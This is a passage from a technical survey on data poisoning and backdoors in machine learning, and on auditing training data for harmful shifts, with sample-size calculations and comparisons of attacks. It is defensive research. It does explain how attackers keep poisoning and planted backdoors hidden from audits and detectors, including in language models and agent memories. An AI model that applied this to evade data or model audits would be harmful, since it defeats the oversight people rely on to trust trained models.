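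LeDoux correctly warns that influence through the order of training data evades every audit of the data's contents, but an audit of the order could still find it. One of the two successful orders was a random shuffle, so a single pass would look normal. Comparing passes could reveal the repeated order, because independent shuffles would practically never produce the same order twice.

An attacker who controls only the first few examples achieves much less. Li, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Neurons Die*, chose which 100 of the 60,000 MNIST images a small network trained on first, aiming to switch off parts of it. After five passes, accuracy was 95.0%, against 95.9% with normal training. They ran each condition once, and choosing 50 images did less damage than choosing 20, so much of the difference may be chance. In a separate attack, they added 200 synthetic images to a shuffled training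 set, which lowered accuracy to about 86–88% in most conditions. That attack changes the contents of the dataset, which an auditor can inspect.

Souly and colleagues found a similar pattern when they fine-tuned language models on poisoned examples. Poisoning worked best when the examples were spread evenly through training, and about as well when 100 or more came at the end, but it mostly failed when they came at the beginning. This casts some doubt on an example from Light Blue Touchpaper, a Cambridge security blog, in which a lender uses representative data but begins training on ten rich men and ten poor women. Later examples may undo much of that early bias.

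An attacker who only contributes data usually can't choose its order. Doing that requires access to the storage system or the software that delivers examples to the model. Shumailov and colleagues point out that learners rarely test or enforce random sampling. A learner who generates the shuffle from a recorded random seed can check afterwards that the examples arrived in the shuffled order.

### Contamination that matches the moments

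The moments of a distribution are the averages of a value, its square, its cube and so on. Two very different distributions can share many of them. For example, a variable that equals 0 two-thirds of the time, and √3 or −√3 one-sixth of the time each, has the same first five moments as a standard bell curve: 0, 1, 0, 3 and 0. Its sixth moment is 9, while the bell curve's is 15. A plot of the values would show three spikes, but a test based only on the first five moments would find no difference.

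When the data has many features, the attacker can confine the odd shape to one direction unknown to the auditor and leave a normal bell curve in every direction perpendicular to it. In d dimensions, a randomly chosen direction typically overlaps the hidden one by only about 1/√d, and the difference in the sixth moment is multiplied by the sixth power of that overlap. With 784 dimensions, the difference falls from 6 to about 0.00000001, and detecting it would take nearly 10²¹ samples.

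An auditor with unlimited computing time could find the spikes with far fewer samples by searching a fine grid of directions, but the number of directions grows exponentially with the dimension d. This is an information–computation gap, meaning that the data contain enough evidence but no known fast method can extract it.

Nobody has proved that every fast method must fail, so researchers prove failure for broad classes of methods. A **statistical-query algorithm** can obtain the average of any function with values between −1 and 1, accurate to within a tolerance τ, but has no access to individual samples. About 1/τ² samples are enough to answer one query, so an algorithm that needs a tiny tolerance needs a huge dataset in practice. If the data along the hidden direction match the first m moments of a bell curve, any statistical-query algorithm needs either a number of queries exponential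 in a power of d, or a tolerance that shrinks as d to the power −m, up to a constant factor in the exponent.

**Low-degree** evidence concerns tests that compute a polynomial of limited degree from the data. Low-degree tests and statistical-query algorithms include most standard statistical methods, but not all fast algorithms. For example, if every record obeys an even-or-odd rule hidden among many features, solving linear equations finds the rule quickly, although no efficient statistical-query algorithm can. When only some records obey the rule, the known methods become much slower as the number of features in the rule grows.

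### An attacker who hides samples

*High-Dimensional Gaussian Mean Estimation under Realizable Contamination* (Diakonikolas, Kane and Pittas, 2026) proved such a gap for an attacker who hides samples instead of adding them. The attacker may hide a sample with a probability of up to ε that depends on its value. The learner sees that some samples are missing but not their values.

Suppose the limit is 20% and the true mean is 0.05. The attacker can hide more of the high values than the low ones, so that the visible data follow a bell curve centred on 0 out to about 2.2 standard deviations on either side. The true mean is then detectable only in the tails. Diakonikolas and colleagues show that a further small adjustment near the centre can remove the remaining differences in the low-order moments. An efficient test can then no longer use those moments, and a search of the tails has to cover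 every direction.

*High-dimensional estimation with missing data* (Verchand, Pensia and colleagues, 2026) studies the same attacker. For a constant limit ε, it finds that estimating the mean to within ρ standard deviations takes roughly d·e^(1/ρ²) samples in principle, but roughly d^(1/ρ²) with the efficient methods it considers. For d = 784 and ρ = 0.5, ignoring constants, that is about 43,000 samples against 400 billion. The theorems don't specify the constants, so these figures illustrate the size of the gap but aren't a guide to planning an audit.

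The gap also depends on the learner's task. For linear regression with the same kind of missing data, Verchand and colleagues give a fast method that comes close to the theoretical limit.

Corrupted samples can also create a gap between the amount of data that is enough with unlimited computing time and the amount that a fast method needs. Suppose the task is to estimate a mean with d coordinates, only k of which differ from zero. With clean data, a fast method needs on the order of k log d samples. *Privacy Induces Robustness* (Georgiev and Hopkins, 2022) shows that the same number is enough when an attacker has corrupted some of the data, if computing time is unlimited. Earlier work cited in that paper shows that fast methods need on the order of k² samples when the data is corrupted. For a million coordinates of which 100 differ from zero, and ignoring constants, the two numbers are about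 1,400 and 10,000. The k² lower bound covers all fast algorithms, but it depends on a variant of the planted clique conjecture, which is that no fast algorithm can find a small, fully connected group hidden in a random network. The statistical-query bounds don't depend on a conjecture, but they cover only one class of algorithms.

### Backdoors planted in the model

Computational limits can also protect a dishonest trainer. In 2022 Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues showed how, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a company that trains models for others could plant backdoors that no efficient test can find.

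In one construction, the backdoor's trigger contains a digital signature that only the holder of a secret key can produce, so an auditor who can only query the model can't find an input that activates the backdoor. In another, for a simple kind of network, the trainer tampers with the random numbers used to set up the model. The tampered numbers look like draws from a bell curve but have a pattern in a secret direction, like the hidden direction above. Even an auditor who can read all the model's parameters can't efficiently tell them from untampered numbers.

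The training data in these attacks can be clean, so auditing the data would not reveal them. A learner who distrusts the trainer can avoid the attack by retraining the model with his own random numbers. If the data were poisoned, retraining on it would usually plant the backdoor again.

### No detector works against every attacker

Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024), in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*, asked whether a single detector could work against all data-poisoning backdoors. Their result depends on four assumptions:

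- The training set has N independent examples and is equally likely to be clean or backdoored. In a backdoored set, each example comes from the attacker's distribution with a fixed probability.
- The detector knows the clean distribution exactly but not the attacker's.
- The attacker's distribution can be anything that is at least 1 − β from the clean one in total variation. When β is small, the two barely overlap.
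- The detector's average error rate must be at most α for every allowed pair of clean and attacker's distributions.

If the number of possible examples is infinite, no detector can guarantee a better error rate than a coin toss. If there are K possible examples, the training set must contain at least about √(βK·ln(1/(2α))) examples. The result also applies to auditors with less information, such as those who have only the trained model and some clean samples.

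The proof resembles the birthday problem. All K possible examples are equally likely in clean data. The attacker picks a random set of βK examples and draws all the poison from it. Until he draws the same example twice, an auditor who doesn't know the set has no evidence of poisoning. With a billion possible examples and β = 0.001, the set has a million members. Even if the entire training set is poison, 100 examples have only a 0.5% chance of containing a repeat, and by the formula the auditor needs about 1,270 examples for a 10% error rate. An auditor who knew the set could usually decide from a single example.

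Pichler and colleagues apply the formula to real datasets and get a minimum of 10⁹⁴² examples for MNIST and about 100,000 for a table of heart-disease records. The MNIST figure greatly overstates the practical difficulty because it counts every possible arrangement of pixels and allows any clean distribution, including one in which all arrangements are equally likely. Real handwritten digits are far more predictable, and an auditor can use that predictability.

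The theorem also doesn't require the attack to do any damage. A "backdoor" here is any distribution sufficiently different from the clean one, and the clean data in the proof contain no pattern for a model to learn. The result therefore rules out a detector that catches every change, but not one that catches every harmful change. It doesn't contradict the proof by Esfandiari and colleagues, because their test covers only attacks that change the model's predictions in a specified way.

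Pichler and colleagues also give a small example in which the attack does cause damage. The detector measures every example along one fixed direction and checks whether the values follow their clean distribution. An attacker who knows the direction can move and relabel points without changing those values. In the example, the attacker replaced about half of 150 examples, enough to change the classifier's decision boundary, and the test still did not detect the attack (p = 0.24).

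### What the theorem leaves possible

Detection remains possible when there are few kinds of example, as in the loan records, which have only four combinations of sex and decision. A second theorem by Pichler and colleagues guarantees that about 4,100 records are enough to detect any change of at least 0.1 in total variation, with both error rates at 5% or less. The auditor needs to know the clean frequencies but not what the attacker did. An auditor who also knew what to look for would need only the 270 records calculated earlier.

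For larger problems, the auditor has to make assumptions about the attack or the clean data. A third theorem covers cases in which those assumptions let the auditor learn, from clean samples alone, to recognise data from another distribution. With enough clean samples, the auditor can then do almost as well as someone who knows both distributions. A check for small image patches can therefore work well against patches, but passing it is not evidence that other backdoors are absent.

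An auditor who has the training data and knows the training method could in principle train the model himself, and so do anything that an auditor with only the model can. In practice, examining the model as well can help. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) report an effect in language models that survived every data-level check they tried, though audits of the trained models sometimes caught it.

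Pichler and colleagues also criticize how researchers evaluate detectors. Almost all the studies they examined tested only backdoored models and didn't report how often the detector flags a clean one, so a detector that flagged every model would get a perfect score.

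## Testing for harmful shift instead of any shift

Even without an attacker, new data rarely match old data exactly. Suppose the common word from the first example rises from 50% of messages to 51% because the staff started a new project. An auditor with 40,000 messages will usually detect the change and raise a false alarm. Collecting more messages makes this worse, because even smaller changes become statistically significant.

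Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust a PFN*, show how common alarms over harmless shifts can be. They collected 14 shifts and called a shift harmful if it lowered a model's accuracy by more than 4.8 percentage points. Seven were harmless by this standard. In one, a model trained to predict men's incomes from 1994 US census records had to predict women's incomes. The men's and women's records differed greatly, but accuracy rose from 82% to 91% because fewer women had high incomes, so "low" was usually the right answer. A test based on maximum mean discrepancy, set to a 5% false alarm rate on unchanged data, raised the alarm every time on this shift and on four of the other harmless ones.

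One remedy is to tolerate small differences. *USAD* (2026), which studies the detection of adversarial inputs, recommends testing whether the distance between old and new data exceeds an allowance for ordinary drift. But if the auditor tolerates a total variation distance of 0.02, an attacker who controls 2% of the data stays within that limit however much damage he does.

The alternative is to test only for changes that could hurt the learner. These tests usually assume that the learner has trusted, labelled data from P and receives unlabelled inputs from Q. Here, a shift is harmful if a model trained on the data from P makes too many mistakes on the inputs from Q. The tests only indirectly address the separate problem of damage from retraining on the new data.

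### Testable learning with distribution shift

Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2024), in *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, turned this idea into a formal guarantee. An algorithm receives labelled examples from P, whose labels follow an unknown rule f from a known class of rules, and unlabelled examples from Q. It either rejects the new data or accepts them and returns a predictor. Two conditions must hold, each with probability at least 1 − δ:

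- Soundness: if the algorithm accepts, its predictor disagrees with f on at most a fraction ε of inputs from Q. (Here ε is an error rate, not the poison fraction.)
- Completeness: if the inputs from Q have the same distribution as those from P, the algorithm accepts.

Except with small probability, the algorithm therefore rejects only when there is a shift. It may accept or reject a harmless shift. This makes the problem much easier than testing whether P and Q are equal, which can take a number of samples exponential in the number of features. The algorithm also needs no assumptions about Q.

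One class for which this is efficient is linear classifiers whose boundary passes through the origin. Suppose the clean inputs follow a standard bell curve in every direction and the labels contain no errors. The algorithm then works as follows:

1. Learn the boundary from the old data, accurately enough that it lies within a small angle β of the true one.
2. Mark the inputs whose angle to the learned boundary is less than β. The predictor can be wrong only in this narrow band.
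3. Count how many new inputs fall in the band, and reject the new data if the share is too large.

If the new inputs are twice as long as the old ones but point in the same directions, the algorithm accepts them because none has moved closer to the boundary in angle. A test of equality would detect the change, since with hundreds of features the two distributions barely overlap. If an attacker instead moves 30% of the inputs into the band, the total variation distance is much smaller, but the algorithm rejects the data.

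For ε = 10% and δ = 5%, the formulas that Klivans and colleagues give lead to these sample sizes, ignoring a constant factor they leave unspecified:

| Features | Labelled old examples | Unlabelled new examples |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | about 12,000 | about 1,100 |
| 784 | about 11 million | about 42,000 |

If the labels are noisy and no linear classifier fits the data perfectly, their method needs more new examples, about d⁴/(ε²δ) for d features, which is already 20 million for 10 features. The running time is still polynomial. The guarantee is also weaker, because the predictor's error can now reach ε plus a constant multiple of λ, the lowest total error that any single classifier in the class achieves on the old and new data. They prove that no algorithm can avoid a dependence on λ.

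Other classes are harder. If the boundary does not have to pass through the origin, the running time for noise-free labels rises to d^O(log 1/ε). For convex regions, any such algorithm takes time exponential in d, although ordinary learning is faster. *Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift* (2025) extends the approach to regression and some neural networks.

These efficient methods all rely on assumptions about the clean inputs. Klivans, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift*, showed that without such assumptions, the task is at least as hard as a long-standing open problem in learning theory, even for linear classifiers. They also showed that an efficient method exists for linear classifiers, with no assumptions about either distribution, if the learner can ask for the labels of inputs of its choice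 before it sees the new data.

Rejecting a whole dataset because of a few bad inputs is wasteful. *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Gkrinias and colleagues, 2026) gives an algorithm that rejects individual inputs instead. The algorithm may reject only a small, fixed share of clean inputs, and its predictor must make few mistakes on the new inputs that the algorithm accepts. Within each predicted class, the algorithm searches for a polynomial of the features whose average is much larger on the new data than on the old, removes the new inputs where the polynomial's value is most extreme, and repeats.

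They also cover a version of the whole-dataset guarantee in which the algorithm must accept when P and Q are close in total variation. This rules out rejections caused by slight natural drift, which the original definition allowed.

### Classifiers trained to disagree

The formal methods don't cover the large models that people deploy. *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift* (Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan, 2022) proposes a practical test, the Detectron, for any classifier already in use. Covariate shift means that the inputs change but the relationship between inputs and labels stays the same.

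The auditor trains a second classifier g by the same method as f, but with the goal of both fitting the old labelled data and disagreeing with f on the new inputs. All the disagreements together carry less weight than one old example, so g should disagree with f only where this does not worsen its fit to the old data.

If the new inputs resemble the old ones, g can't disagree with f on them without also making mistakes on data like the old data. If g can disagree without making such mistakes, the old data support both answers equally well, and f's answer is little better than a guess. For the linear classifier above, g could tilt the boundary slightly and disagree with f only in the narrow band. Training g to disagree with f is a way to look for such regions in models too complex for a formula.

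A flexible model can learn to disagree with f on a few inputs of any kind, so the auditor needs a baseline. Ginsberg and colleagues repeat the procedure 100 times on fresh samples of old data and raise an alarm if disagreement on the new inputs exceeds the 95th percentile of disagreement in these runs. Each run trains up to five classifiers in sequence, each on the inputs where the earlier ones still agreed with f. A second version of the test uses the entropy of the classifiers' combined predictions, which is high when they spread their probability over many labels.

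They tested it on CIFAR-10.1, a newly collected counterpart to the CIFAR-10 test images, on Camelyon17, which contains tissue slides from several hospitals, and on heart-disease records from several countries. The table gives the share of 100 random samples in which each test detected the shift, at a 5% false-alarm rate:

| Dataset | Detectron (entropy), 10 / 20 / 50 new inputs | Best of seven other tests at each size |
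|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.1 | 35% / 56% / 92% | 33% / 52% / 74% |
| Camelyon17 | 97% / 100% / 100% | 42% / 62% / 89% |
| Heart disease | 45% / 88% / 100% | 15% / 51% / 98% |

Detecting a change of hospital from ten images is impressive. But all three shifts lowered the model's accuracy, so the table can't show whether the test would also flag harmless ones. The theorem proves only that enough disagreement implies a shift in the inputs, and the model may still be right on unfamiliar inputs.

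Ginsberg and colleagues also warn that the test can miss harmful shifts if the original model comes from a poorly specified class. They point out that false alarms could leave some groups with worse service if people rely on them. For example, a model trained on photographs of light-skinned celebrities quickly set off the alarm on photographs of other people.

### A shift signal and a harm signal

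Nguyen and colleagues adapted the idea to tabular foundation models, which take a table of labelled rows together with some new rows and predict the missing labels without training on that table. Their test, CALD, briefly adjusts the model's final layers to keep its predictions correct on a set of trusted rows while changing its earlier predictions on 128 new ones. These aims conflict when the new rows are familiar, and the loss on the trusted rows stays high. If the new rows are unfamiliar, the aims barely interfere and the loss falls, so an unusually low loss on the trusted rows signals a shift.

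They tested CALD with two models, TabPFN and TabICL. With the better model for each dataset, CALD detected six of the seven harmful shifts at least 99% of the time and raised no alarm at least 92% of the time on four of the seven harmless ones. On two other harmless shifts, in bank-marketing and hospital-readmission records, it raised false alarms more than 90% of the time with either model. Choosing the better model after the fact also overstates how well the test works. With TabPFN alone, CALD detected the shift between hospitals in Camelyon17 only 19% of the time.

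The identity behind the Cauchy–Schwarz bound explains the false alarms. If h is 1 on the model's mistakes and 0 elsewhere, the fall in accuracy is the increase in the average of h, E_P[(q/p − 1)h]. Accuracy changes only when probability moves onto or off the model's mistakes, but the shift signal responds to movement anywhere. With identical settings, the signal was about 25 times stronger for a harmless shift in credit-card records than for the heart-disease records, where accuracy fell by 15.6 points.

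Nguyen and colleagues therefore add a harm signal, the fall in the model's confidence. It is the average probability the model gives to the correct label on trusted data, minus the average probability it gives to its own top answer on new data. If the model's confidence matches its accuracy on both, the signal equals the fall in accuracy. The combined test raises the alarm only when both signals are high:

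| | Harm signal low | Harm signal high |
|---|---|---|
| Shift signal low | No visible problem, no alarm | Harm without visible shift, or unreliable confidence, no alarm |
| Shift signal high | Harmless shift, no alarm | Harmful shift, alarm |

They evaluated this on seven harmless and eight harmful shifts, using TabPFN with fixed settings. Averaging their results over the datasets gives:

| Rule for raising the alarm | Silent on harmless shifts | Alarm on harmful shifts |
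|---|---|---|
| Shift signal only | 50% | 80% |
| Harm signal only | 76% | 97% |
| Both signals | 83% | 77% |

Nguyen and colleagues present the harm signal as a filter for the shift signal's alarms, and it removes many false alarms with little downside. But using the harm signal alone led to the right decision more often than using both signals.

Their results suggest that harm without visible shift is fairly common, although they expect it to be rare because unfamiliar inputs usually make these models less confident as well. When a model trained on photographs had to classify paintings, cartoons and sketches, its accuracy fell by 28 points. The harm signal detected this every time, but the shift signal detected it only 37% of the time, so the combined test missed 63% of cases. For the heart-disease records, the harm signal detected the harm 98% of the time and the combined test 29%.

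### What these tests change for an attacker

Testable learning is designed so that, whatever inputs the attacker sends, the algorithm almost certainly rejects the data if the predictor is wrong on more than a fraction ε of them. This does not contradict the theorem that no detector works against every backdoor, because the algorithm may accept changes that do no harm.

Poisoning usually does its damage when the learner retrains on the new data, and the certified predictor can also help detect this. The predictor labels all but a fraction ε of the new inputs correctly, so if it disagrees with the supplied labels noticeably more often than that, some of those labels must be wrong. If ε is 1%, an attacker who flips 5% of the labels will cause disagreement on at least 4% of inputs, but one who flips only 0.5% may escape notice.

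An attacker might also want the algorithm to reject the new data, which would stop the learner from using it. Under the original definition, even a harmless alteration can trigger a rejection. The versions that tolerate small shifts or reject individual inputs make this attack harder.

**Unlabelled data can't reveal a change in the correct labels.** Fraudsters who learn to imitate ordinary purchases change which purchases are fraudulent, perhaps without much changing how purchases look overall. Nguyen and colleagues simulated an extreme case by permuting the labels and leaving the inputs alone. Accuracy fell by 52 to 98 points, but on nine of ten datasets the shift signal distinguished the altered data from the original no better than it distinguished two unchanged samples. The harm signal would not have changed either, since it uses only the inputs of the new data. In testable learning,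 such a change makes λ large, and the algorithm can't estimate λ without labels for the new data.

A modest number of trusted labels largely solves this problem. About 290 randomly chosen, newly labeled examples are enough to distinguish a 10% error rate from a 5% one, with false-alarm and miss rates of 5% each. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) defines harm as an excessive rise in the model's expected loss above its normal level, and limits the false-alarm rate.

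Targeted attacks are harder to catch because all these tests measure harm as an average over the new data. Suppose the attacker's chosen inputs make up 0.1% of that data. If the predictor gets every one of them wrong, its error rate rises by at most 0.1 percentage points, far below the 4.8 points that counted as harmful above. A batch of 128 inputs has only a 12% chance of containing even one of them. With 10 features, certifying an error rate of 0.1% would take about 10 million new examples instead of 1,100, and the predictor could still be wrong on all the targeted inputs. An auditor can test a group of inputs separately, but has to know which group to suspect.

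The guarantee for testable learning holds even if the attacker knows the algorithm, as long as the trusted data are clean and meet its assumptions. Disagreement tests have no such guarantee. Nguyen and colleagues exclude adversarial inputs from the scope of their test, and they prove that it detects a shift only under a condition that failed on all ten datasets they checked.

Experiments with known attacks give only limited reassurance. One of the tests in *USAD* detected every batch of images altered by a standard attack on the classifier and flagged only 7.8% of batches from CIFAR-10.1. But *USAD* treats CIFAR-10.1 as harmless because nobody attacked those images, whereas Ginsberg and colleagues treat the same shift as harmful because accuracy falls. An auditor therefore has to decide whether the test should detect attacks or failing models. An attacker who knows the combined rule of Nguyen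 and colleagues needs to keep only one of its two signals low to avoid detection, for example by choosing inputs on which the model is confidently wrong.

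## Comparing attacks on one scale

Published figures rarely show which of two poisoning attacks is more dangerous, because papers measure damage and stealth in different ways. Some report damage as extra test error, others as attack success rate or lost reward. Stealth may mean image similarity, a small poison fraction, a small statistical distance or getting past one particular defence. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues note that researchers don't generally agree on how to define the risk of detection, and Mohus and colleagues note that there is no standard way to measure stealth.

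### Seven metrics for language models

To clear up this confusion in work on language models, Fendley and colleagues proposed common definitions. Their abstract counts six metrics, but the text defines seven:

| Metric | Proposed definition |
|---|---|
| Attack success rate | Average success score over poisoned test inputs |
| Clean performance | Average score on untouched test inputs, by whatever measure suits the task |
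| Efficiency | How attack success and clean performance change with the poison fraction |
| Persistence | Attack success after further training, a defence or a change of task |
| Clean label | Whether people would give the altered examples the labels they carry |
| Input stealthiness | Average score for how natural the poisoned inputs look |
| Model stealthiness | A detector's score for how unlikely the model is to be poisoned |

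These definitions separate properties that can rank the same attacks differently. Fendley and colleagues describe one method that reached 90% success by poisoning 0.145% of a dataset when the attacker could change labels, but needed 1.5% when the attacker couldn't. Changing labels made the attack stealthier by poison fraction but less stealthy by its labels.

The definitions of input and model stealthiness don't put stealth on a common scale, though, because each paper can use its own score for either one. A 0.9 for fluent grammar can't be compared with a 0.9 from a test of the model's features. Neither definition includes a false-alarm rate. The formula for input stealthiness also averages over poisoned test inputs, which someone auditing the training data never sees.

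Whether an attack survives a defence is an equally poor way to compare attacks when nearly all of them survive. The defence these papers tested most often, ONION, removes words that make a sentence less fluent, and almost every attack got past it.

*Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* (2025) argues that average success over random targets is a misleading measure of damage because it mixes easy targets with hard ones. If an attack always works on easy targets and never on hard ones, its success rate equals the share of easy targets in the sample. The paper recommends also reporting success on the hardest targets.

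Most of the experiments on poisoning leave out at least one quantity that a comparison would need:

| Study | Damage | Visibility | Missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frederickson and colleagues | Accuracy from 96.1% to 87.8% on artificial data | Rank among outliers in three public tables | Damage on the tables where they measured visibility |
| Koh and colleagues | Spam-filter error from 3% to 24% | Survival of five filters | Chance that an audit of the whole dataset raises an alarm |
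| Seddik and Seddik | Attack success of 97% with feature learning, 15% without | Trigger strength and poison fraction | Any auditor's test or sample size |
| Mohus and colleagues | Correlation from 0.13 to 0.48 | Feature frequencies and image quality | Power of a test on pairs of features |
| Carnerero-Cano and colleagues | Normalised test error | Attacker's weight α and the gain from each defence | Probability of detection |
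| Esfandiari and colleagues | 88% success on traffic signs | 72% of triggered signs caught, 0.2% of clean signs flagged | Amount of clean data the test needs |
| Souly and colleagues | Perplexity up by more than 200 | 250 poisoned documents | Any detector's error rates |

### Detection sample size as a common unit

Mohus and colleagues suggest ranking attacks by the information a simple detector would need. A level-0 attack changes the number of examples, so the detector needs only the original count. A level-1 attack changes how often a single feature appears. A level-2 attack, such as their own, changes how often two features appear together but not how often each appears overall.

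An auditor can use an attack's level to choose a suitable test, but not to work out how much data the test needs. Raising the share of messages that contain a common word from 50% to 51% is a level-1 attack, and an auditor needs about 27,000 messages to detect it with 5% false alarms and 5% misses. The altered loan records were a level-2 attack, and about 270 of those records were enough to detect it.

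The detection sample size is therefore a more useful unit than the level. For two known distributions, the detection sample size is roughly the inverse of the squared Hellinger distance, 1 − Σ√(pq), if the two error rates may sum to a constant such as one tenth (Vallinayagam, Pensia and Jog, 2026, *On the Sample Complexity of Robust Binary Hypothesis Testing*). This holds for any kind of change the attacker made.

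The squared Hellinger distance stays finite even when manipulated data contain values that clean data never take. In the example where 2% of messages have an otherwise impossible length, the KL divergence is infinite, but the squared Hellinger distance is about 0.01. This gives an estimate of about 100 messages for detecting the manipulation, and the exact number is 114. For the common word, the same rule gives 20,000 instead of 27,000, which is close enough for a first comparison.

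The conversion can change how stealthy an attack looks. When Mohus and colleagues replace 58% of the photographs in their example, the share showing men without high cheekbones falls from 29% to zero. An auditor who knows how common this combination is in the clean data can detect that it is missing by checking nine labelled photographs. If the attacker replaces only 20% of the photographs, the auditor needs to check about 65.

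*MEMSAD* (2026), a paper on attacks that poison the stored memories of AI agents, also converts signal strength into a number of samples. For error rates that sum to at most 5%, it gives lower bounds of one to three samples for known attacks and 15 for a hypothetical attack with a weak signal. These samples are the clean examples used to calibrate the detector, not the suspect entries being tested. If the detector's scores follow bell curves, the best test would need between one and ten independent suspect entries for the known attacks and 62 for the weak one.

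Anyone reporting a detection sample size has to specify whether a sample is a training example, a triggered input or a whole trained model. Comparing 60 of one with 60 of another also requires knowing how hard each is to obtain.

### A protocol for comparing attacks

No single study sets out a full procedure for comparing attacks, but published work supplies four of the steps:

1. **Fix the learner and the attacker's access.** Fendley and colleagues ask researchers to state what their attacker knows, because many papers leave readers to infer it from the experiments.
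2. **State the auditor's data and clean reference.** Juarez, Yeom and Fredrikson (2022), in *Black-Box Audits for Group Distribution Shifts*, define an audit as a game. A coin toss decides whether a model learns from the reference distribution or another one, and the auditor has to say which. She can query the model, and she knows the reference distribution, the training method and the size of the training set.
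3. **Fix the false-alarm rate.** Juarez and colleagues train control models on clean data and set the alarm threshold from those, so that ordinary variation between training runs doesn't count as evidence. The miss rate needs a limit too, because Pensia and colleagues show that the number of samples depends on both rates and not just on the smaller one.
4. **Measure damage against a clean run.** Mohus and colleagues did this with several models of each kind. For a targeted attack, the comparison should include the hardest targets.

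The other four steps are a synthesis. Researchers have used parts of them separately, but not as a standard way to compare attacks:

5. **Convert visibility into a detection sample size.** If the auditor's sample is fixed, use the share of attacks caught at the chosen false-alarm rate instead.
6. **Plot the frontier.** Run each attack at several strengths, and keep the settings that no other setting beats on both damage and visibility. Normalised objectives and budget curves already trace such curves, but in units that don't carry over from one study to another.
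7. **Repeat with a stronger auditor.** For example, give the auditor the frequencies of pairs of features as well as single ones, or access to the trained model as well as the data.
8. **Repeat with natural drift as the baseline.** Carnerero-Cano and colleagues divided their data into training and test sets at random, because with a division by date they could not have told the attack's damage from natural change. Real learners train on past data and predict the future, so a realistic comparison needs the division by date, with a clean run over the same period.

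Juarez and colleagues show that the second and third steps are practical even for an outsider. Using only queries, they looked for training sets that underrepresented a demographic group. The area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a test ranks a shifted case above a clean one, was between 80% and 100%.

The auditor can also apply several distance tests to the same sample, as Lafargue, Laurindo Monteiro and colleagues (2025) did in *Exposing the Illusion of Fairness*, a paper on fairness audits. Each test then needs a stricter threshold, because four tests with a 5% false-alarm rate each can together flag up to 20% of clean samples.

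### Data-level and model-level visibility

The seventh step matters because an attack that is almost invisible in the data can still be obvious in the model. Hu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Stealthy World Model Manipulation via Data Poisoning*, measured visibility in the data and in the model separately. They studied world models, which predict an environment's next state so that an agent can plan its actions. Each model had learned from a million clean records of a state, an action and the state that followed. The learner then fine-tuned it on 5,000 more records, of which the attacker could alter up to 10%.

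Data-level deviation is the average relative gap between the next states in the fine-tuning records and the predictions of a trusted model. Model-level deviation is the average relative gap between the fine-tuned model's predictions and what happens when the agent acts. Hu and colleagues compared each with its own clean reference on 12 simulated tasks, including these five:

| Task | Reward | Data-level deviation | Model-level deviation |
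|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid walking | 868 to 775 | 0.090 to 0.090 | 0.092 to 0.110 |
| Dog running | 637 to 478 | 0.051 to 0.052 | 0.052 to 0.064 |
| Cheetah running | 838 to 806 | 0.028 to 0.034 | 0.026 to 0.036 |
| Pushing an object | 1,784 to 1,641 | 0.080 to 0.081 | 0.080 to 0.171 |
| Lifting a cube | 193 to 175 | 0.031 to 0.032 | 0.019 to 0.068 |

Data-level deviation rose by 21% on the running cheetah task and by no more than 11% on any other. Model-level deviation rose on all 12 tasks, by 9% to 258%.

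The two measures also rank the attacks differently. The attacks on the running dog and on pushing an object look equally stealthy when measured by the data, but the pushing attack is far more visible when measured by the model. The deviation more than doubled for pushing, compared with a 23% rise for the dog. The pushing attack also did less damage, reducing the reward by 8%, compared with 25% for the dog.

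Hu and colleagues say they "do not claim model-level indistinguishability". They treat data-level deviation as the more direct measure of stealth because the harm may already have happened by the time anyone monitors the deployed model. But a learner could test the fine-tuned model on trusted records before deploying it, which might reveal some of the deviation. The test could still miss the model's worst errors, since these may occur in situations that the agent reaches only by following bad predictions.

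The experiment doesn't fully isolate the attack's effect on the model because it measures model-level deviation against the clean model before fine-tuning. Some of the rise could therefore come from fine-tuning on a small dataset. Fine-tuning on the same 5,000 records without the poison would separate the two effects. On the pushing task, random alterations did more damage than the designed attack, lowering the reward to 1,476 with a model-level deviation of 0.176.

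An unchanged average is also weak evidence of stealth, because the attack was designed to keep altered records about as far from the trusted model's predictions as ordinary ones. Hu and colleagues therefore tried a sequential detector, which adds up the deviations along a trajectory (a run of consecutive records). On the pushing task, it had an AUC of 0.864 against an aggressive version of the attack and caught 40% of cases with a 6% false alarm rate. Against the stealthier version in the table, it did hardly better than chance, with an AUC of 0.509 and 8% of cases caught.

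If trajectories are independent, an auditor who counts alarms needs about 14 poisoned trajectories to detect the aggressive version with 5% false alarms and 5% misses. Detecting the stealthier version at the same error rates takes about 1,750, assuming that the gap between alarm rates of 8% and 6% is real and not noise. With 100 steps per trajectory, 5,000 records make only 50 trajectories, so this detector could catch the aggressive version but not the stealthier one. A better detector might catch both, and Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their tests don't rule this out.

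The attacker's access has to be fixed before attacks are compared, because otherwise damage that comes from greater access would be credited to the attack itself. In the experiments, installing a malicious model directly reduced the humanoid's reward to 307, while altering only records reduced it to 775. When reward was plotted against model-level deviation, data poisoning came close to the curve for direct replacement on the walking humanoid, but fell well short of it on a simulated hand twirling a pen.

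### Two attacks that change places

Even with the learner, the attacker and the test fixed, the ranking of two attacks can depend on how much data the auditor has. Suppose two hypothetical attacks do the same damage:

- **Attack A** raises the share of messages that contain a common word from 50% to 53%.
- **Attack B** puts a value that never occurs in clean data into 0.01% of messages.

The auditor knows what to look for in both cases and accepts a 5% false alarm rate. The common word's share also drifts naturally from month to month, with a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points around a known average of 50%. All the messages come from the same month.

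| Messages inspected | A caught, if there were no drift | A caught, with drift | B caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 60% | 39% | 10% |
| 10,000 | almost 100% | 60% | 63% |
| 100,000 | almost 100% | 63% | almost 100% |

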